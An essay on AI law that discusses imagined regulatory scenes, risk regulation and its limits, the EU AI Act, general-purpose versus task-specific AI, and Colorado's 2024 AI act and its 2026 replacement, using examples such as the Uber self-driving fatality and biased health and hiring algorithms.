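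Judges sometimes state in their opinions what scene they had in mind. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, and the Supreme Court held that this was not a search. The defendant had warned that such a ruling would let police watch any citizen in the country. The Court answered that if technology ever allowed such surveillance, "different constitutional principles" might apply. The justices thus made clear that they were thinking of a simple beeper. In *Carpenter* and again in *Chatrie*, the majority could therefore cite *Knotts* itself when it refused to apply the old ruling to phone data.

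## What the idea means for writing AI law

Kaminski doesn't work through an AI case in the 2021 essay. She mentions driverless cars in a remark about consumer trust, and a footnote cites work on automated software in government agencies. Her later papers on AI law rest mainly on the method she shares with Jones, the legal construction of technology. When she explains that method in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), she cites Jones and her own *Authorship, Disrupted*, not the 2021 essay. A lawyer who looks for imagined regulatory scenes behind AI statutes is therefore extending the essay, but only slightly, since people who write AI laws also have typical systems and harms in mind.

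### One chatbot, four bodies of law

Kaminski and Jones (2024), in *Constructing AI Speech*, discuss systems such as ChatGPT that produce convincingly human speech in large quantities. They propose to look at what each body of law governs, what it is for and which institutions apply it. In their view, whether such speech "disrupts" the law is "the wrong question" because it makes the law look as if it could only react, and hides the fact that a problem in one area of law may be routine in another.

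Suppose a chatbot on a shop's website tells a father that a child's car seat passed a crash test, when nobody tested it. No employee wrote the sentence, and the program had no human intention to deceive. The first three columns of the table below follow Kaminski and Jones, and the last applies them to the car seat.

| Body of law | What it governs | Main aims | The question about the car seat |
|---|---|---|---|
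| First Amendment | Speech and speakers | The various goals of free speech theory | Does the Constitution protect an answer that no person meant? |
| Content moderation law | Platforms and networks | Balancing harm against free speech and innovation | If people repost the answer, what must the network do? |
| Risk regulation | Risky complex systems | Reducing physical and dignitary harm | How often does the program invent test results, and who checked? |
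| Consumer protection | Businesses and consumers | Fair and efficient markets | Did the shop mislead a customer? |

Kaminski and Jones argue that the machine's lack of intent is a puzzle only in the first row. This seems right for the car seat, because a consumer protection agency would care about what the shop's website told the father, regardless of what went on inside the program. But a dispute can involve more than one of the four areas. If a state fines the shop, the shop may argue in its defence that the First Amendment protects the answer, which would raise the puzzle about intent again.

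In 2021 Kaminski treated a changed scene as one kind of "legal disruption", and she cited her own unpublished 2017 manuscript, "Legal Disruption: How Technology Disrupts the Law". She has since changed her mind about which question to ask. But the 2021 essay already presented the changed scene as an example of legal construction, so her underlying view has changed much less.

That essay's central observation, that technology can remove a practical constraint on behaviour, also still holds, whether or not anyone calls it disruption. For example, the labour of writing plausible product reviews used to limit fraud, but chatbots make it easy to write thousands of them. The later essay, by Kaminski and Jones, adds a first step, choosing the body of law. Kaminski and Jones also want lawmakers to start from their values and act on them early, whereas Warren and Brandeis, in the 1890 example, acted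 after the cameras had arrived.

### Calling a harm a risk

Risk regulation, the third row of the table, is the subject of Kaminski's longest treatment of AI law. She argues that lawmakers who use it make three choices: to treat harms as risks, to use its tools to address them, and to adopt one particular model of risk regulation.

Kaminski's account of a fatal crash shows why the first choice matters. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car warned its backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Vasquez's phone had been streaming a video, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Told this way, the case is about a harm involving one victim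 and one careless driver.

The National Transportation Safety Board also examined Uber's role. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, and Uber did little about this beyond firing those it caught looking at their phones. It had also overridden Volvo's automatic braking, which according to Volvo's tests would have avoided the crash 17 times out of 20. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the immediate cause, but called it a typical effect of automation and criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture."

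Kaminski thinks this second account is in many ways more accurate. It is also the one that could prevent the next crash. But adopting it means tacitly accepting that self-driving cars are coming and that they will kill some people. In the 2021 essay's terms, one could say the two accounts start from different imagined scenes. A prosecutor pictures a driver and a victim on a dark road, while a safety regulator pictures a fleet of cars over several years, which makes it easy to lose sight of Herzberg.

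The general case for risk regulation is still strong. Someone who sues over a decision by an AI system has to show what caused it, but the system may be too complex for her to examine, and the developer may say that nobody could have foreseen the result. Expert witnesses are expensive, and each person's loss may be too small to pay for them. A regulator who requires tests before launch avoids most of these problems and can get the design changed for everyone. Some decisions, such as how much efficiency to give up for fairness, also affect a whole society, and a judge hearing a dispute between two parties is badly placed to make them. Kaminski made several of these arguments in earlier work and still finds them "often quite convincing," but she complains that she and others had not looked at what else comes with choosing risk regulation.

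### Policy baggage

When lawmakers borrow an approach from another field, they also import its tools, habits and known problems, which Kaminski calls policy baggage. Risk regulation has long been used to control chemicals, food and medicines, so its weaknesses are well documented.

It works best on harms that people can count. One of Kaminski's examples is a program that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The program predicted each patient's medical costs, which are easier to measure than need, and used them as a stand-in for it. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients, partly because they had less access to care. The program therefore rated them as healthier than they were and picked out fewer than half as many Black patients as it otherwise would have. A regulator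 who asks for a score for "fairness" or "dignity" could make the same mistake.

Another problem is that experts may make policy while appearing to do science, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the "science charade". For example, American regulators chose a factor of one hundred to convert the results of animal studies into the amount of a carcinogen that people could safely eat. The number looked scientific, but it rested largely on the regulators' judgement about how careful to be. The public has little chance of debating such a choice, because few people outside the field can see that it is one.

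Risk regulation also tends towards fixing a technology so that people can use it. Kaminski calls this "techno-correctionist", a term she borrows from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. How serious a fault it is depends on the case. The researchers who exposed the health program wanted a better measure of need, and a patient who would then get extra care has good reason to agree with them. Kaminski's criticism is more convincing for NarxCare, a program that rates patients' risk of abusing opioids. Critics found that it can flag cancer patients as "shopping" for drugs because they see several specialists. Kaminski also cites research that found no scientific evidence that prescription monitoring programs of this kind reduce overdose deaths. If they don't, making NarxCare's scores more accurate may be the wrong goal.

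Finally, risk regulation usually pays nothing to the people it fails to protect. It can also take away their right to sue. In 2008, for example, the Supreme Court held that federal regulation of medical devices blocked claims under state law. None of the AI laws that Kaminski examined gives companies such immunity, but she expects ordinary lawsuits to fail often, for the same reasons that made risk regulation attractive. When they fail, regulators also lose a source of information about which rules are not working.

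Much of this baggage belongs to a narrow version of risk regulation. Kaminski defines the field broadly enough to include bans and licences, and a ban is not an attempt to fix anything. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) combines risk assessment with rights for individuals. A legislature could also add a compensation fund. So her argument counts against using light risk regulation alone, and she says there are good reasons to use at least some of it.

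### The tools lawmakers leave out

Kaminski sorts the tools of risk regulation into three groups. Precautionary tools include bans and licences. Assessment and mitigation tools require a developer to look for risks and reduce them. Post-market tools, such as monitoring and recalls, apply once people are using the product.

She then compared five texts: the GDPR, the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, two American bills (one in Congress, one in Washington State) and the voluntary AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All five relied chiefly on the second group, an approach she calls risk regulation "lite". They relied most on impact assessments, in which an organisation examines its own system and records what it did about the risks.

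None of the five set up a true licensing system. The Washington bill came closest, because a state official would have had to approve each assessment before an agency could use the system. Kaminski thinks lawmakers have also neglected conditional licences, which a regulator could limit to certain uses and withdraw. They have made little use of kill switches, emergency training or fixed thresholds for shutting a system down. In a summary for Lawfare, *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, she urges regulators to add to impact assessments or move away from them.

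Her third choice concerns the model. She finds at least four, and a program that ranks job applicants can illustrate how far apart they are:

- Under the quantitative model, which grew up in American agencies between the 1960s and the 1980s, officials would estimate how much harm the program does and compare it with the benefits.
- Under the model of democratic oversight, which Kaminski takes from the National Environmental Policy Act, an assessment would give the public a way to hold the decision-makers to account.
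- Under what she calls the UK version, a regulator would decide how much of its limited staff and enforcement to spend on hiring programs, given the risks elsewhere.
- Under enterprise risk management, which NIST's framework follows, the employer would manage the program's risks much as it manages its other business risks.

Under the last model, an employer could truthfully say it does "risk assessment" even if no outsider ever sees the result. Lawmakers who agree on the phrase may therefore disagree about nearly everything that matters to the applicant.

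### The AI Act and the scene of product safety

The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, and the final Act entered into force in August 2024. Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025) that the Act's core comes from European product safety law. The Act sorts AI systems into risk tiers. It bans some practices, applies risk regulation to high-risk systems and leaves others to self-regulation.

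Kaminski and Selbst describe the result as a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and softer technical standards within. The legislators left much of the detail to European standards organisations, which are private bodies. A joint committee of two of them is writing standards for the Act. Wagner's worry applies here, because a committee that sets the acceptable gap in error rates between men and women has made a political decision, even if it publishes the answer as a technical standard.

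The AI Act also contains no individual right of redress, although its drafters justified it largely by concern for fundamental rights. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a person can complain to her national data protection authority and take that authority to court if its answer doesn't satisfy her. Kaminski and Selbst caution that courts may find that people can rely directly on some of the Act's provisions.

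They point out that the Act treats AI systems as products when it could have treated them as bureaucratic processes. The idea of an imagined regulatory scene helps explain why this matters, though applying it to the Act is an inference. Product safety law suits something like an elevator, which an inspector can examine before anyone rides in it and which does the same job in every building. When a program helps a welfare office decide who gets benefits, the outcome also depends on how busy the clerk is, whether she dares to overrule the program and whether the claimant can appeal. An inspection before sale would miss most of this. Kaminski had already said of the draft Act that a regulator used to approving elevators would probably have less relevant expertise than one used to data processing.

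### When the AI in the lawmakers' minds changes

The April 2021 draft of the EU AI Act came out a year and a half before ChatGPT. Legislators later added provisions on general-purpose AI, which, as Kaminski and Selbst note, depart from the Act's product safety framework. Technology can thus disrupt an AI law's imagined scene while legislators are still writing the law.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain what changed. For a decade, policymakers worried mostly about systems that do one job, such as scoring loan applicants. The developer trains such a system on some past cases with known outcomes and holds others back for testing. An evaluator can then run the system on the held-back cases and count its mistakes. She knows what the system is for and what kind of input it will get, and another evaluator can repeat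 the test. Requirements for audits and impact assessments assume that all this is possible.

Developers train a general-purpose model on a much broader exercise, such as filling in missing words, and people then use it for thousands of jobs, so there is no single task to test. An evaluator can use a benchmark, a standard set of questions meant to measure a general ability such as reasoning, but a good score may not predict much about how well the model will do a particular job. The harms also vary with the job. A model that writes children's stories may produce unsuitable material, one that drafts legal documents may invent facts or expose a client's secrets, and one that writes code may create security holes.

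Wang and colleagues discuss two further differences. General-purpose models raise legal concerns that were absent or minor before, and these concerns bring in new groups of experts and interested parties. Several companies may also contribute to one product, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a fault.

Lawmakers who regulate the model itself have to rely on features that all its uses share, such as its size or the computing power used to train it. These are easy to measure but don't predict harm well. Some bills mix the two kinds of AI. A New Mexico bill covers systems that generate content, yet requires developers to disclose the "factors in the data" behind an output. That requirement makes much more sense for a loan score based on income and debts than for a paragraph of text.

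Wang and colleagues write about assumptions and regulatory targets. Calling these assumptions an imagined regulatory scene is an inference, but it is useful because it separates two situations. When an employer starts to rank applicants with a chatbot, the employer, the applicants and the law against discrimination remain the same, but the auditor may no longer have a set of past cases that matches what the system was trained to do. She has lost an affordance, much as the homeowner lost the protection of the fence when drones arrived. When a parent asks the same chatbot for a bedtime story, nobody is making a decision about anyone, so rules about fair decisions have hardly anything to apply to. This is closer to the complete change of setting that interested Balkin and Siegel.

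In the first of the two situations, a regulator can try to give the auditor a new tool, for example by requiring the employer to test the chatbot on its own applications and repeat the test whenever it changes the instructions. In the second, lawmakers need to rethink what they are worried about. Both responses fit Wang and colleagues' main recommendation to regulate uses and their effects, and to rely only sparingly on technical measures such as computing power.

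### Colorado changes its approach

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on "high-risk" AI systems in 2024 and repealed it two years later. Wang and colleagues mention the 2024 act among measures that suit task-specific AI. The act would have imposed a broad system of governance on organisations that use high-risk systems, according to the law firm Constangy's analysis, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026.

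The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* repeals and replaces the old provisions. The new act applies when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about a consumer (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

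According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a consumer must receive certain disclosures after a decision goes against her. She can ask for the personal data the tool used, have factual errors corrected, and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration." The attorney general enforces the act, and a violation counts as a deceptive trade practice. Until 2030, he must give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem before taking action. The National Law Review describes the larger change as a move from comprehensive risk assessment to transparency, notice and recourse.

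The repeal was driven more by politics than by technology, which would not have surprised Balkin and Siegel, and it should not be read as a response to general-purpose AI. It followed two years of delays and failed amendments, and a federal lawsuit. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that the attorney general had said he would not enforce the old act that summer, and that President Trump had issued an executive order challenging state AI laws.

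In Kaminski and Jones's classification, Colorado has moved from risk regulation towards consumer protection. Kaminski's 2023 article predates both Colorado acts, but her criticisms help show what the state gained and lost. It gained some of the individual recourse that she found missing elsewhere. If a lender turns a woman down because its software confused her with someone else, she can now find this out and have the error corrected.

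She would get less help if the fault lay in the software's overall pattern of decisions. Another of Kaminski's examples is a recruitment program that Amazon built in 2014 and trained on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and graduates of women's colleges. An applicant could have checked her data and found no errors. A human reviewer might have reversed the decision on her application, but the program would still have marked down the next woman. Amazon's team found the pattern by examining the system as a whole, and the company decided not to use it. An impact assessment is meant to make other companies examine their systems in the same way.

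How well human review works also depends on how free the reviewer is to disagree with the software. Most states require doctors and pharmacists to consult databases and tools such as NarxCare or risk losing their licences, and the police use the databases to find doctors who prescribe too much. The safe course is therefore to refuse the patient, even though NarxCare's maker says that doctors and pharmacists have the final word on a prescription. A reviewer in Colorado will be in much the same position if her employer counts how often she overrules the software.
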